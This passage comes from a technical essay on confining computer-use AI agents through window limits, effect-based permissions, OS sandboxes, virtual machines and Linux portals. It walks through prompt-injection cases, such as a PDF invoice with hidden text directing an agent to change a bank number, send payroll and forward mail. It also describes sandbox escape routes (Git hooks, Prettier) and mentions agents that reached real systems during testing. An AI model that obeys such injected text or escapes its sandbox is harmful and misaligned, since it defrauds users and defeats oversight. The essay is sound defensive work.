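These tools can have different boundaries within one product. In Cowork's local sessions, shell commands run in a virtual machine, according to Anthropic. File access, web requests and local plug-in servers run directly on the user's computer under the application's own permission rules. On Anthropic's Pro and Max plans, this arrangement now applies only to tasks that began on the device before 6 October 2026. A user who knows only that Claude's code runs in a virtual machine could easily overestimate how much of its work is isolated.

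Effects can also pass through another agent session. In the coding tab of the desktop app, Claude can read what other sessions have been doing and send them messages. If the receiving session has broader permissions, it could take actions for the sender that the sender isn't permitted to take itself. Anthropic has several protections against this. Claude Code labels each message with the session that sent it, and the receiving session follows its own permission settings. A session that nobody is watching can't send or receive messages through this feature. The label gives the receiving model a reason to be careful, but the model still has to judge whether the user would want the request carried out.

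### Rules for effects instead of windows

One response is to make permissions cover effects instead of windows. A user who wants an agent to answer one email wants to permit one reply to one person, not all use of Mail. That permission would be the same whether the agent used the mail app, a website or a connector, and it would not allow a forwarding rule the user never requested.

Anthropic trains Claude to avoid risky operations such as transferring funds, but tells users not to rely on this training instead of blocking sensitive apps. A firmer limit needs software that identifies what an action would do and can block it, whatever the model decides.

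Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) built such a system, CSAgent, and describe it in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*. It attaches rules to an app's functions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the rules depend on the user's goal. The table shows their example for deleting a file.

| User's intention | Conditions for deletion |
|---|---|
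| Clean up temporary files | The file is in a temporary folder and is old enough |
| Remove a particular file | The user named the file, and the system doesn't depend on it |
| Organise files in bulk | The files are confirmed duplicates or out of date, and a recent backup exists |

CSAgent prepares the rules before anyone uses the agent. A language model reads an app's documentation, or its source code if the app is graphical, and sorts the functions into three groups. Harmless functions can always run, and dangerous ones, like resetting the system, need special handling such as the user's confirmation. For the functions in between, the model predicts why a user might want them and writes conditions for each intention. Developers can then review and correct the rules.

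When the user makes a request, another language model picks out the relevant intentions and details, such as the recipient of a message. Before each action, an operating-system service finds the matching rules and compares them with the request and the current state of the device. If a condition fails, CSAgent either asks the user or gives the agent a hint about what went wrong.

Graphical apps need an extra step, because the position of a click doesn't identify the function it will run. CSAgent finds the control at that position and matches its identifier to the code that runs when someone presses it. The rule therefore depends on the code the control runs, not its label.

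In the mail example, the app's developer could write a rule that allows the agent to open a link only if the user asked for it. CSAgent would then refuse a click on any other link, even though a window limit would allow it. It would have to refuse the click before the mail app passed the address to Chrome, because the mail app's rules don't apply there.

The design also gives injected text less influence. The user's request and the device's own records determine whether a condition holds, so text on a hostile web page can't make the checker relax a rule. An attack can still succeed if the harmful action meets the conditions, or if the model that wrote the rules wrongly marked a function as harmless. Gong and colleagues also assume that the operating system and the apps are trustworthy.

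The evaluation compared CSAgent with an agent that had no protection and with one that wrote new rules while it worked. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Benchmark | How the agent acts | No protection | Rules written during the task | CSAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Calls to tools | 47.18% | 4.82% | 1.97% |
| AgentBench | Command line | Not reported | 1.00% | 0.11% |
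| AndroidWorld | Graphical Android apps | Not reported | 5.09% | 1.21% |

Gong and colleagues summarise these results as blocking 99.36% of attacks. They used a geometric mean, which gives a lower figure for attacks that get through than an ordinary average does when the results differ widely. An ordinary average of the three CSAgent results puts the share blocked at about 98.9%, which is still high.

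The kind of test matters more than the choice of average. Of the three benchmarks, only AgentDojo used prompt injection. For the other two, the researchers paired users' requests with actions that didn't match them and checked whether CSAgent detected the mismatch. The graphical result therefore shows that the rules could recognise a mismatched action on Android, but not how CSAgent would perform against an attacker who keeps looking for an action that the rules permit. After a round of revisions to the rules, CSAgent blocked every case in those two benchmarks, but the same cases had already exposed the gaps in the rules.

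CSAgent also completed fewer of the users' tasks under attack on AgentDojo, 35.48% compared with 53.75% for the unprotected agent. Many of these tasks depended on email or web content, which the researchers had marked as untrusted, so CSAgent stopped to ask for confirmation, which ended the task in the test. In normal use the task could continue after the user answered, but the outcome would again depend on how carefully they read the prompt. CSAgent increased running time by 6.83% on average and by 48.46% on AgentDojo.

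Extending this to ordinary desktop software would take a lot of work. The Android apps needed an average of about 150 sets of rules each, and CSAgent needs a graphical app's source code to write those rules. For most commercial software, only the maker has that code.

### Covering every route to the same effect

Rules for one function don't help if the agent can get the same result another way. An agent that can't share a document through a dialog might be able to share it with a shell command. Zhu and Wang designed their authorization system to address this problem.

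A sink is a place where a change becomes lasting, such as a document store or a messaging service. A route is a path from one of the agent's interfaces to a sink. To set up the system, an administrator works backwards from each sink to find every dialog, command and tool that can reach it. The software then represents these routes as a network and removes the point where authorization is checked. If any route still reaches its sink, the agent could bypass the check, so the software rejects the setup.

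The system translates every request into the same ten fields, including the operation, resource, recipient and purpose. A request to share a document therefore reaches the policy in the same form whether it came from a dialog or a command. If the policy allows the request, the system issues a ticket valid only for that route.

The ticket can't be used on another route because requests that look equivalent may have different defaults. For instance, a sharing dialog might let the recipient read a document by default, while the corresponding command lets them edit it. At commit, the system translates the request again, compares the result with the ticket, and rechecks the permission and the current state.

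Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions. An agent might have permission to read a confidential document and to send messages outside the company, but not to disclose the document. The system labels what the agent has read. If a later message to an outsider uses that material, the system treats the message as a disclosure, which needs its own permission. The label remains even if the agent reads the document through a window and sends the message through a connector.

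Zhu and Wang tested a reference version with 12 kinds of effect, including sending messages, deleting documents and granting access. The agent could request each one through a graphical interface, a command line, an API, a script or a tool server, which makes 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios through two versions of the software and recorded 3,464 step-by-step logs. Every outcome matched the design. The system allowed 960 requests, refused 2,312, and allowed the other 192 only after the agent had changed route and prepared the action again.

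They also worked out how many scenarios simpler checks would have decided correctly.

| Check | Correct decisions out of 1,732 |
|---|---|
| Guard on the graphical interface only | 576 (33%) |
| One policy shared by all interfaces | 1,440 (83%) |
| Full system | 1,732 (100%) |

The graphical guard in the first row is the closest to a window limit, since it leaves every other interface unguarded. The shared policy did much better but missed the 96 cases in which the agent switched routes, the 96 in which something changed before commit, and the 100 harmful combinations. These percentages depend on the mix of scenarios, which Zhu and Wang chose. The graphical guard would have scored higher if fewer scenarios had involved attempts to use another interface.

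The perfect score shows that the software follows its specification. It is weak evidence of how often real attacks would succeed, because the scenarios were a fixed list and no attacker adapted to the system. Zhu and Wang have kept the code and traces private, so other researchers can't yet repeat the test. They also tested the system with requests modelled on two existing agent projects, but did not run it inside either one.

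### Where an ordinary desktop could check an effect

The guarantee covers only registered routes, and some routes are hard to register. Zhu and Wang advise leaving shell and script access out of the system unless that access offers only a restricted set of operations, because the software can't determine the effect of every possible command. The clipboard, screenshots and shared files would each need their own rules.

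An ordinary desktop depends on all of these. The table suggests the last practical place to check each kind of effect and the main obstacle there.

| Route | Last practical check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A link or attachment opens another app | The operating system, before it starts the app | The request comes from the mail app, with no record of the agent's permission |
| Another program reads a shared file | The file system, when the agent saves the file | The file may look harmless until another program uses it |
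| The user pastes copied text | The receiving app | The user is the one who pastes it |
| An approved app runs code | The operating system, through limits on files and network | The limits don't reveal the purpose of the code |
| A signed-in service makes a change | The service's own server | The server can't tell the agent from the user |
| The agent uses a connector | The connector, before it sends the request | The same change may be possible through the screen |

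A rule about effects is easiest to enforce at the connector. A request to send an email through a connector contains the recipient and the text in separate fields, so software can check them against what the user permitted. A click on "Send" contains only a screen position, so the helper would have to read the recipient and the text from the window, and the app might change either one before sending.

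The view that permissions should govern effects instead of windows faces a serious difficulty, because rules about effects work best for the actions that least need screen control. Anthropic reserves screen control for apps that Claude can't reach in a more precise way, such as a company's internal dashboard. The makers of these apps often provide no interface where another program could inspect a proposed change.

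App makers and online services could still add checks for the few effects that matter most, such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. They would first need a way to recognise the agent. An employer could provide one by giving the agent its own account with access to a single shared mailbox. The mail service could then block that account from creating forwarding rules, whichever window or tool the agent used. This wouldn't help someone whose agent works in their personal account, because the service can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

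Window limits are practical because the helper can enforce them without the app's cooperation or information about what its buttons do. For example, it can block clicks outside an old accounting program from the first day, even if the program's maker has gone out of business. But it can't identify which clicks inside the program will send a payment.

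## What operating-system isolation enforces

A program has to make a request to the operating system to open a file, connect to a server or start another program, and the operating system can refuse. The refusal is the same whether the request began with a click, a script or a sentence hidden in an invoice, so operating-system isolation doesn't depend on checking clicks. Like a window limit, however, it can't recognise a payment.

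The table lists the main kinds of isolation.

| Kind of isolation | What enforces it | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel | The files, network and system calls of one program and the programs it starts |
| Windows integrity level | The kernel and the window system | Changes to files and windows that have a higher level |
| Separate account | The kernel, through file permissions | Access to another account's files, settings and saved logins |
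| Separate desktop session | The window system | Access to another desktop's windows, clipboard and input |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor | Access to anything outside the virtual machine that its owner hasn't shared |

### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox attaches restrictions to a program when the program starts. Suppose an agent runs a Python script that tries to change a file in the user's SSH folder. Python makes a system call to open the file for writing. The kernel checks the restrictions on that process, which don't permit writing there, and returns an error. The script can try again by starting a shell, but the shell inherits the same restrictions.

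On macOS, the kernel enforces Seatbelt profiles, which list the operations a program may perform. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that on Linux, Codex used Landlock to restrict files and seccomp to block the network. Landlock can allow writing in one folder and refuse it in another, but seccomp can't, because it filters system calls without being able to read the file names they refer to. Another Linux tool, bubblewrap, gives a program its own view of the file system, in which only permitted folders appear.

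AppContainer is the Windows equivalent. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that it suits apps whose makers know in advance what the app will need. OpenAI decided against it because a coding agent may run almost any developer tool.

Unsloth, which makes software for training and running language models, offers both a sandbox of this kind and a weaker alternative. The alternative searches the text of each command for dangerous patterns, such as the Linux command that deletes a whole folder. A text search may miss a script that deletes the same folder without using that command, but the kernel receives a request to delete files in either case.

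The stronger mode adds 50 milliseconds to each tool call on Linux, 110 on macOS and 164 on Windows. Over 300 calls, this adds between 15 and 49 seconds, which is small compared with the time the model spends choosing its actions.

### What the Codex sandbox allows

Codex runs its shell commands in a process sandbox, and OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains the choices behind the default settings. The table shows what a command can do when the user's project folder is managed by Git, a program that tracks changes to code.

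| Request | Default | Cost of this choice |
|---|---|---|
| Change files in the project | Allowed, except in a few protected folders | The agent can still damage the project's own code |
| Read files elsewhere | Allowed wherever the user has access | Commands can read passwords and API keys stored in files |
| Use the network | Blocked | Commands can't download software they need |

OpenAI gives sandboxed commands broad read access because compilers and other tools depend on files all over the machine. The network block makes this less dangerous, since a command that reads an API key can't upload it. But the Codex program runs outside the sandbox and sends the output of commands to the model, so if a command prints the key, the key still reaches OpenAI's servers.

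The protected folders show how a change inside a sandbox can have effects outside it later. One of them holds Git hooks, scripts that Git runs automatically, for instance before it saves a new version of the code. If a sandboxed command could write a hook, the hook would run with the user's full permissions the next time the user ran Git.

OpenAI acknowledges that similar ways out of the sandbox remain. For example, an agent could insert malicious code into the project's copy of Prettier, a tool that formats code. Git often ignores the folder that contains Prettier, so the change might not appear in the list of modified files. If the user's editor runs Prettier on every save, the malicious code would run outside the sandbox.

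A virtual machine would avoid some of these problems, but OpenAI chose to restrict commands in the user's existing environment. Developers adjust their laptops over years, and reproducing their tools elsewhere takes work. Users can also remove the limits. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles: one for reading only, one for changing the project, and "danger-full-access", which turns off the local sandbox.

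The Windows version was harder to build, and OpenAI's first attempt included a limit that only looked like isolation. Its restriction on file changes worked well, though. Codex gave each command a "write-restricted token", a kind of identity that makes Windows check every write twice, once for the user's permission to change the file and once for that of an extra identity OpenAI created for the sandbox. OpenAI then gave that extra identity access to the project folder.

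The first version restricted network access by changing settings that programs usually consult before they connect. It directed web traffic to an address where nothing was listening, and put a fake copy of SSH where programs would find it first. Most ordinary tools then failed to connect. But a program could ignore the settings and open a connection directly, so Wiesen described the protection as "advisory".

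Windows Firewall could enforce the rule but could not single out the restricted commands. A firewall rule for Python would have blocked the user's own Python scripts too, and one for the user would have blocked everything the user ran. OpenAI therefore created two local Windows accounts to run Codex's commands. The firewall blocks outgoing connections from only one of them. Setting this up requires an administrator's approval, which OpenAI had hoped to avoid.

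### Windows integrity levels

File and network rules don't stop a program from clicking in another app's window. Windows restricts this mainly through integrity levels, a rank it assigns to every running program. Most ordinary apps run at medium, programs that the user starts as an administrator run at high, and some sandboxed programs run at low.

According to Wiesen, a program can't change a file whose level is higher than its own, even if the file's normal permissions would allow it. Windows applies the same ranking to simulated input through a feature called User Interface Privilege Isolation. The table shows whether a helper's clicks and keystrokes reach another program's window.

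| Helper's level | Ordinary app (medium) | App running as administrator (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Blocked | Blocked |
| Medium | Delivered | Blocked |
| High | Delivered | Delivered |

A helper normally runs at the medium integrity level, like the apps it operates. Windows will therefore stop it from clicking in a system tool that the user has opened as an administrator, but not in the user's mail program, browser or password manager. Running the helper at low would protect those apps, but it would also stop the helper from operating the spreadsheet the user wants help with, because integrity levels can't allow access to one medium app while blocking another.

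The barrier between Windows integrity levels has gaps. If the user starts the agent as an administrator, the helper runs at high integrity and can operate everything. Windows also lets suitably signed accessibility programs send input to higher levels, because people who depend on these programs need to operate those windows. The barrier blocks input but not screenshots, so a helper can usually capture a window it can't click in.

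When Windows blocks a click for this reason, the function that sends input doesn't indicate why it failed. A helper that assumes the click worked may report success to the model, which will then plan its next step from a false premise. A new screenshot after each action should reveal the problem.

OpenAI considered using integrity levels for the Codex sandbox. It would have run commands at low integrity and lowered the project folder to the same level. But this would have let every low-integrity program on the machine write to the project, including a compromised part of a web browser, because the folder's label would have applied to all programs at that level, not only to Codex.

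Apple's macOS 27.3 beta gives users finer control over automation tools, letting them allow a tool to work with Mail but not Messages, according to IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*. Existing permissions remain valid, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026), so an agent installed earlier keeps its broader access until the user changes it.

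### Separate accounts and desktop sessions

Computers that several people share already keep their users apart. Each person has an account with its own files and saved logins, and Windows gives each one who signs in a separate desktop session, with its own windows, clipboard and input. Microsoft is adapting both for agents. (A desktop session is different from the agent's session of approved access.)

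Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) describes a toolkit called Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC. Developers write one set of rules, and Windows applies them through whichever kind of isolation the task needs. Process isolation, one of two kinds Microsoft announced for an early preview, restricts the files and network addresses that a program can reach while it runs on the user's own desktop. GitHub's command-line coding agent has adopted process isolation.

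Session isolation runs the agent's programs in a separate desktop session under a different account. Microsoft says this protects against fake windows, simulated input and data leaks between desktops. A program in the agent's session can't click in the user's mail app, because that window belongs to another desktop. Windows also records the agent's actions under the agent's own identity, so an administrator can distinguish them from the user's.

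This seems a good fit for computer-using agents, but the first release of session isolation supports only non-interactive sessions. Agents that need to click on a desktop will probably have to wait for a later version.

Microsoft had already built an interactive version, Agent Workspace, for its own agent, Copilot Actions. It gives each agent its own account and desktop, so the agent can work while the user does something else. In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft promises to treat the workspace as a security boundary and apply its usual rules for security fixes to it.

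Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (updated December 2025) describes agent accounts and Agent Workspace as an experimental preview for Windows Insiders, people who test early versions of Windows. The setting that enables them is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the computer.

In the preview, an agent can ask for access to the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. The user can choose to always allow access, decide each time or always refuse. The choice covers all six folders as a group, so a user who lets the agent read one invoice in Downloads also gives it access to everything in Documents. The agent can also use any app installed for all users and any folder open to every account on the computer.

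Agents on Windows can also use local tool servers, small programs that each provide a particular function. Windows runs many of them in the agent's desktop session too. A server there can't reach the user's windows, settings or saved credentials, and it needs permission to read the user's files. That permission is granted to the app that hosts the server, so if a user approves file access for one server to summarise a report, every other server in the app gets the same access. All of them can also use the internet.

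### Virtual machines

A virtual machine is a complete computer in software, with its own operating system. A program that gains full control of that operating system still has to get past the hypervisor to reach the real machine.

Windows Sandbox, which comes with the business editions of Windows, opens a fresh Windows desktop in a virtual machine and deletes everything in it when the user closes the sandbox. OpenAI rejected it for Codex because Codex has to work with the developer's actual files and tools, and because Windows Home doesn't include Windows Sandbox. These objections matter less for an agent that only needs two documents and a spreadsheet program.

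Microsoft also plans to add "micro-VMs" to MXC. These use a hypervisor but start from a much smaller system than a full virtual machine. Microsoft reasons that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes, so riskier work needs a stronger boundary. Windows 365 for Agents already gives businesses full virtual machines.

An agent's commands can run in a virtual machine while the rest of the agent runs outside it. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes in which the agent's program stays on the user's computer and sends each command to a separate Linux sandbox. One uses Apple's container software, and another uses QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines. The third uses WebAssembly, a format for running code in a restricted environment. In all three, commands can reach only the folders and internet hosts that the user has listed.

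The sandboxes can also keep passwords and keys away from the agent. According to Willison, a command that needs an online service sends its request without the real key, and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the key. Code in the sandbox therefore can't copy the key, but it can still use the service while the proxy is running, so injected text could make it delete records there or read private ones.

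### Claude Cowork's isolated code and exposed desktop

Anthropic's Cowork isolates some of its work but not all of it. Since October 2026, new tasks on the Pro and Max plans have run in the cloud, each in a temporary sandbox that Anthropic creates on its own servers and destroys when the session ends. The *Claude Cowork architecture overview* says that both the agent's main program and the code it writes run in this sandbox.

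All network traffic from the sandbox goes through a proxy that the sandbox can't reconfigure, and the proxy allows only listed destinations. The sandbox can't connect to the user's home or office network. It holds only credentials that expire within hours, and the credentials for the user's connectors never enter it.

For screen control, the session reaches the user's computer through the Claude desktop app, and Anthropic warns that there is "no sandbox between Claude and what's on your screen". A script that Claude writes to sort invoices runs on a temporary machine in a data centre, while a click in the accounting program acts on the user's real data. Moving Cowork to the cloud further separated Claude's code from the user's files, but it didn't change the effect of a click.

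Anthropic says that the network rules don't apply to web search, web fetching, connectors or the Chrome extension, so allowing the sandbox to contact only one website doesn't limit Claude to that site.

Some existing desktop users still have the older arrangement, which runs Claude's code in a virtual machine on their own computer. Pluto Security analyzed this version and found that the main service in the virtual machine ran with full administrator rights and with several standard protections turned off. The virtual machine also had no firewall rules of its own. These findings are less serious than they would otherwise be because Anthropic relied on the virtual machine itself as the boundary and controlled the network at other layers. When Pluto asked Cowork to run ordinary network commands, the system blocked them from opening a connection.

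But none of those network controls covered the browser. Cowork used Chrome on the user's actual desktop, with the user's cookies. It opened pages in a separate tab group, which helped the user see what it was doing, but those tabs shared logins with all the others.

### One invoice in four arrangements

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to copy the number, date and total from a PDF invoice into a payments spreadsheet. The PDF also contains instructions, in small grey text, to replace the supplier's bank account number in the spreadsheet, send the payroll file from the Documents folder to an outsider, and create a rule that forwards the bookkeeper's future email to the same person.

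Assume that the model obeys, that the agent can use only the screen, and that every limit works as intended. The four arrangements are:

- **(a) Full desktop access.** The helper runs in the bookkeeper's account and can see and click anything.
- **(b) A window and session limit.** The agent can use only the PDF viewer and the spreadsheet app, for 15 minutes.
- **(c) A separate agent account.** The agent has its own desktop and internet access, as in Microsoft's preview. The bookkeeper has allowed it to use the six folders.
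- **(d) A disposable virtual machine.** It contains copies of the invoice and the spreadsheet and has no network connection. The helper runs outside it and passes screenshots to the model. Afterwards, the bookkeeper takes back the spreadsheet and deletes the rest.

| | What the agent can read | What it can change | What it can send | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Everything the bookkeeper can open | The bookkeeper's files and signed-in accounts | The payroll file, from the bookkeeper's own address | The wrong bank number, the sent file and the forwarding rule |
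| (b) | Both documents, and other files that the two apps can open | The files it can open | Possibly the payroll file, if the spreadsheet app can share it | The wrong bank number and any shared link |
| (c) | Everything in the six folders | Files in those folders | The payroll file, by uploading it to a website | The wrong bank number, the uploaded file and anything the agent saved in the folders |
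| (d) | Copies of the two documents | Those copies | Nothing to the outsider | The wrong bank number, in the returned spreadsheet |

In all four, the model's provider also receives whatever appears in the screenshots.

A separate account and a window limit block different actions. In (b), the agent can't open a browser to upload the payroll file, but the spreadsheet app runs in the bookkeeper's account and may be signed in to a file-sharing service. In (c), nobody is signed in, so the agent can't send email as the bookkeeper or create the forwarding rule, but it can read the payroll file directly and has its own browser.

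The bookkeeper could improve (c) by refusing access to the six folders and sharing one folder that holds only the two documents, which would keep the payroll file out of the agent's reach. Microsoft says users can share files with an agent's account the same way they would with a relative or colleague who uses the computer. A window limit inside the agent's desktop could also keep the agent out of the browser.

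None of the arrangements keeps the wrong bank number out of the spreadsheet, because the task requires the agent to change that file. The requested change and the attacker's are both changes to the same file, so isolation can't allow one and block the other. If the bookkeeper pays the next invoice from that spreadsheet, the money goes to the attacker.

A virtual machine makes unwanted changes to a spreadsheet easier to catch, because the original stays outside, where the agent can't alter it. A program can then compare the original with the returned copy. For example, it could accept one new row in the payments table and reject any other change. The program only has to check the result against the expected change, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack. This check would be harder to write for a less predictable task, such as tidying up a report.

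If an attacker takes over the helper in (a) or (b), they get everything the bookkeeper's account allows, because the window limit was part of the helper. In (c), they get only what the agent's account can reach, provided the helper runs in that account.

The virtual machine in (d) gives no such protection, because its helper runs outside it, in the bookkeeper's account. Moving the helper inside would solve this, but the virtual machine would then need a network connection to the model's provider. The attacker could then try to upload the two documents to their own account with the same provider, and a proxy that checks only the destination would allow the upload.

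### Access that users bring inside

The disposable virtual machine does well in this example partly because the task needs little access. Suppose the invoice is in the bookkeeper's webmail instead. The bookkeeper signs in to the mail service inside the virtual machine and allows a connection to it. The agent can now read the whole mailbox, send messages and create the forwarding rule, which will remain after the virtual machine is deleted. The hypervisor still isolates the virtual machine, but it doesn't control the mail account.

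Shared folders cause a similar problem in the other direction. If a virtual machine can write to the user's Documents folder, the agent can save a spreadsheet there that contains a malicious macro. The macro has little effect inside the virtual machine, but it runs with the user's permissions if the user later opens the spreadsheet on the real desktop and allows macros. Giving the virtual machine read-only access and collecting its output from a separate folder reduces this risk, provided someone checks the output.

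Network lists are also less precise than they look. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, points out that an agent that takes control of a permitted service can use that service's connections as well. Data can also leave through a service that is working normally, because a list that allows a file-sharing site usually allows every account on it, including the attacker's. For the bookkeeper, the best list is often an empty one, but many tasks need at least one website.

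These are all forms of ambient authority, which is why Anthropic tells Cowork users to pay more attention to what Claude can read and do than to where it runs. A dedicated mail account from the employer also helps, because the agent can sign in to it from the virtual machine without gaining access to anyone's personal messages.

### Flaws and missing sandboxes

Isolation also depends on the software that enforces it. The kernel of an ordinary operating system is large, and a flaw in it may let a program escape a process sandbox. A hypervisor usually exposes less to attack, but hypervisors have had flaws too. In several incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, agents being tested reached real systems outside their test environments.

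A sandbox can also fail to start. GitLab's agent platform sandboxes tasks on a customer's build machine only if the required software and permissions are in place. By default, if the sandbox can't start, the task runs without it and the log shows a warning. The task may finish normally, so a developer who doesn't read the log will have no reason to suspect that the sandbox's network limits never applied. In version 19.6 and later, administrators can make such tasks fail instead.

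In Cowork's older local sessions, if the virtual machine won't start, Claude can't run shell commands until the machine recovers. Claude can still use its file and web tools in the meantime.

Isolation can also make supervision harder. Companies often install security software that checks employees' computers for suspicious programs, but this software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine or its cloud sandboxes. Anthropic advises companies that depend on this monitoring to consider the gap before adopting Cowork. They can collect Cowork's own activity records instead, although those come from the product they are trying to supervise.

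## Window access granted by the operating system itself

A window limit in the helper has no effect on a program that bypasses the helper. The operating system can enforce the same limit more firmly because part of it already draws every window and directs each click to one of them. If that part blocks access to the mail app's picture, a compromised helper can't get the picture by skipping its own checks. The strength of a window limit therefore depends mostly on what enforces it, and operating systems differ widely in how much they enforce.

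### X11 and Wayland

Linux is the clearest example of this because its desktops have used two display systems with opposite rules. X11 dates from the 1980s, and Wayland is its replacement.

On an X11 desktop, one program can read what the user types into another. Anyone can test this by running xinput, a standard diagnostic tool, in a terminal. It prints a code for every key the user presses, including those in an administrator's password typed into a different window. The security engineers Martin Peres and Timothée Ravier explained in a talk covered by LWN's *XDC2012* that X11 isolates users from each other but does not isolate the programs that one user runs. Any program with the "magic cookie" that the display server generates has full access to the input and output of the other programs.

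X11 programs can also send simulated clicks and keystrokes through an extension called XTEST. According to the notes for libei (2020), a newer input library, XTEST provides no useful separation or control, though many programs still need it.

On X11, an attacker who takes over the helper can therefore access every window on the desktop, as can any other malicious program with access to the display. Restricting which files a program can access doesn't prevent this.

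Peres and Ravier reviewed several attempts to fix X11. One, XSELinux, could control which programs used the mouse or drag-and-drop, but it couldn't restrict input to the currently selected app, and most Linux distributions left it out or turned it off. Another approach gave each group of apps its own display server, which isolated the groups well but made it harder to share information between them.

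Under Wayland, a program called the compositor draws the screen and receives all input. Wayland's *Preface* (2012) describes how the kernel passes a click to the compositor, which checks its record of what is on the screen to find the window that should receive it. The compositor then converts the click's position into that window's coordinates and sends the event there. Other programs don't receive the event, so an ordinary program can't record the user's keystrokes the way xinput does.

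The core Wayland protocol has no way to simulate input, so an agent's helper has to use another route, and the desktop can ask the user for permission first. Older X11 tools still run through a compatibility layer, Xwayland, but can no longer access the whole desktop freely. *Exploring the Fragmentation of Wayland, an xdotool adventure* found that KDE, one of the main Linux desktops, showed a permission prompt when a program running through Xwayland used XTEST, the X11 extension for simulating input. X11 programs that share an Xwayland server can still watch each other.

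### Asking a Linux desktop for one window

An app that wants to capture the screen normally asks through a portal, a system service that handles requests for things the app can't reach itself. Flatpak's *ScreenCast* specifies the request. For an agent's helper, it works as follows:

1. The helper opens a capture session.
2. It states whether it wants windows, whole screens or a new virtual screen. The default is whole screens, so a helper that needs only one window has to ask for windows. It can make this choice only once per session.
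3. It asks to start. The desktop normally shows its own dialog, and the user selects a window.
4. The system gives the helper an identifier for a video stream of that window.
5. The helper connects to PipeWire, the service that carries the video. Only the streams the user selected are available on that connection.

The helper never receives images of the other windows, so it doesn't have to crop them out or be trusted not to send them. It also doesn't receive the selected window's position, because the system reports positions only for whole screens. An attacker who controls the helper can request another window, but the user will normally see another dialog. The system can also close the session at any time.

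### Input is harder to confine

Flatpak's *Remote Desktop* portal limits input by type of device, not by window. A program requests device types, such as a keyboard, a pointer or a touchscreen, and the user chooses which to allow.

A helper can give a pointer position relative to a captured window's stream, and the system works out where that is on the screen. This removes some of the coordinate arithmetic that can send a click to the wrong window. But the helper can also move the pointer a given distance from its current position, and the specification doesn't require the system to stop the pointer at the window's edge.

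A keyboard event specifies a key and whether it is up or down, but doesn't identify a window or stream. Suppose a user shares only a spreadsheet and allows keyboard input. If the mail app has the focus, the helper's keystrokes go to the mail app, even though the helper can't see it. A compromised helper could probably also run a command without seeing the terminal, by pressing the shortcut that opens the desktop's search box, typing "terminal", pressing Return and entering the command.

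A compositor could close this gap. Newer programs send simulated input through libei, and once a helper has connected this way, the portal rejects input sent by the older method. According to *libei 1.6.0*, the program on the receiving side, usually the compositor, decides whether to process each event. The compositor could therefore keep a list of approved windows for each helper and apply it like this:

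```
when simulated input arrives from a helper:
    window = the window that would receive it
    if window is not on the helper's approved list:
        discard the input
    otherwise:
        deliver it to window
```

This rule is a sketch and not part of the portal standard. It would be more reliable than the helper's own check because the compositor would both test the input and deliver it. If a calendar reminder appeared over the spreadsheet, the compositor would detect that the click was about to land on the reminder and discard the click. The rule wouldn't help if a web page swapped one button for another inside the approved window.

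Cua's *Platform support* describes a plugin for Hyprland, a Wayland compositor, that comes close to having the operating system grant window access. The plugin gives agents two input "seats" of their own. A seat is a set of input devices with its own focus, so the agent can type in one window while the user types in another. Before each action, Cua's driver checks that the target is a Wayland window belonging to the intended process. The plugin is off by default, and it works only with apps that accept input from the extra seats.

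Agents can also bypass the portal. *computer use linux* describes an agent tool that can send pointer input either through the portal or through /dev/uinput, a kernel interface for creating virtual input devices. Linux normally reserves that interface for the administrator. If the user gives the agent access to it, the compositor receives the agent's clicks as if they came from another mouse, and no portal dialog appears.

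Accessibility control also bypasses the compositor's handling of input. According to Cua's *Linux and Wayland*, its driver can turn a request to click at a point into a request to activate the control there, but raw keystrokes need a portal grant or a compositor that supports them. For complete mediation, a Linux desktop would have to apply the window limit to accessibility requests too.

### How long a grant lasts

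The portal has three rules for keeping a permission:

| Mode | How long the permission lasts |
|---|---|
| 0 (default) | It isn't saved for another session |
| 1 | As long as the app is running |
| 2 | Until the user revokes it |

None of these modes sets a time limit, so a desktop that follows the standard can still let a capture session run all night. Mode 2 resembles "Always allow" in Codex, except that it can refer to a particular window.

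*Introduce screencast session restore*, by Stavracas Neto, describes how a helper restores a saved permission with a token. When the user agrees to let a session be restored, the desktop records which window or screen they chose. The portal stores this record and gives the helper an unpredictable restore token that refers to it. In the next session, the helper sends back the token, the portal deletes the stored permission, and the desktop looks for the same window. If it finds a match, capture starts without a dialog, and the helper gets a new token for the following session.

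If the window is gone, the user sees the normal dialog again. But the standard lets each desktop decide what counts as the same window, which is difficult after a restart because every window is new. If a desktop matched windows only by app, it could apply access granted for the budget to the payroll file open in the same app. Matching by title as well would help, unless two documents had the same name.

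Desktops haven't always followed the rules. In *Remote desktop restore token is given when restore is unchecked*, Szczygieł (2026) reported in March that KDE issued a token even when the user had cleared the box allowing one. KDE fixed this in version 6.6.6. In *KDE's Persistence in the remote desktop portal does not work across reboots*, a user reported that both KDE and GNOME, the other main Linux desktop, kept accepting the same token, although the standard allows each token to be used only once.

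The portal service can have flaws, and these can affect every app that relies on it. Debian's *xdg-desktop-portal* page lists one that let a malicious sandboxed app predict the tokens for file transfers and divert files that the user was dragging or copying to another app. Version 1.22.1 fixed the flaw in June 2026, but in late October the page still listed it as open in Debian's stable release. The description doesn't mention screen-capture tokens.

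### Pickers on macOS and Windows

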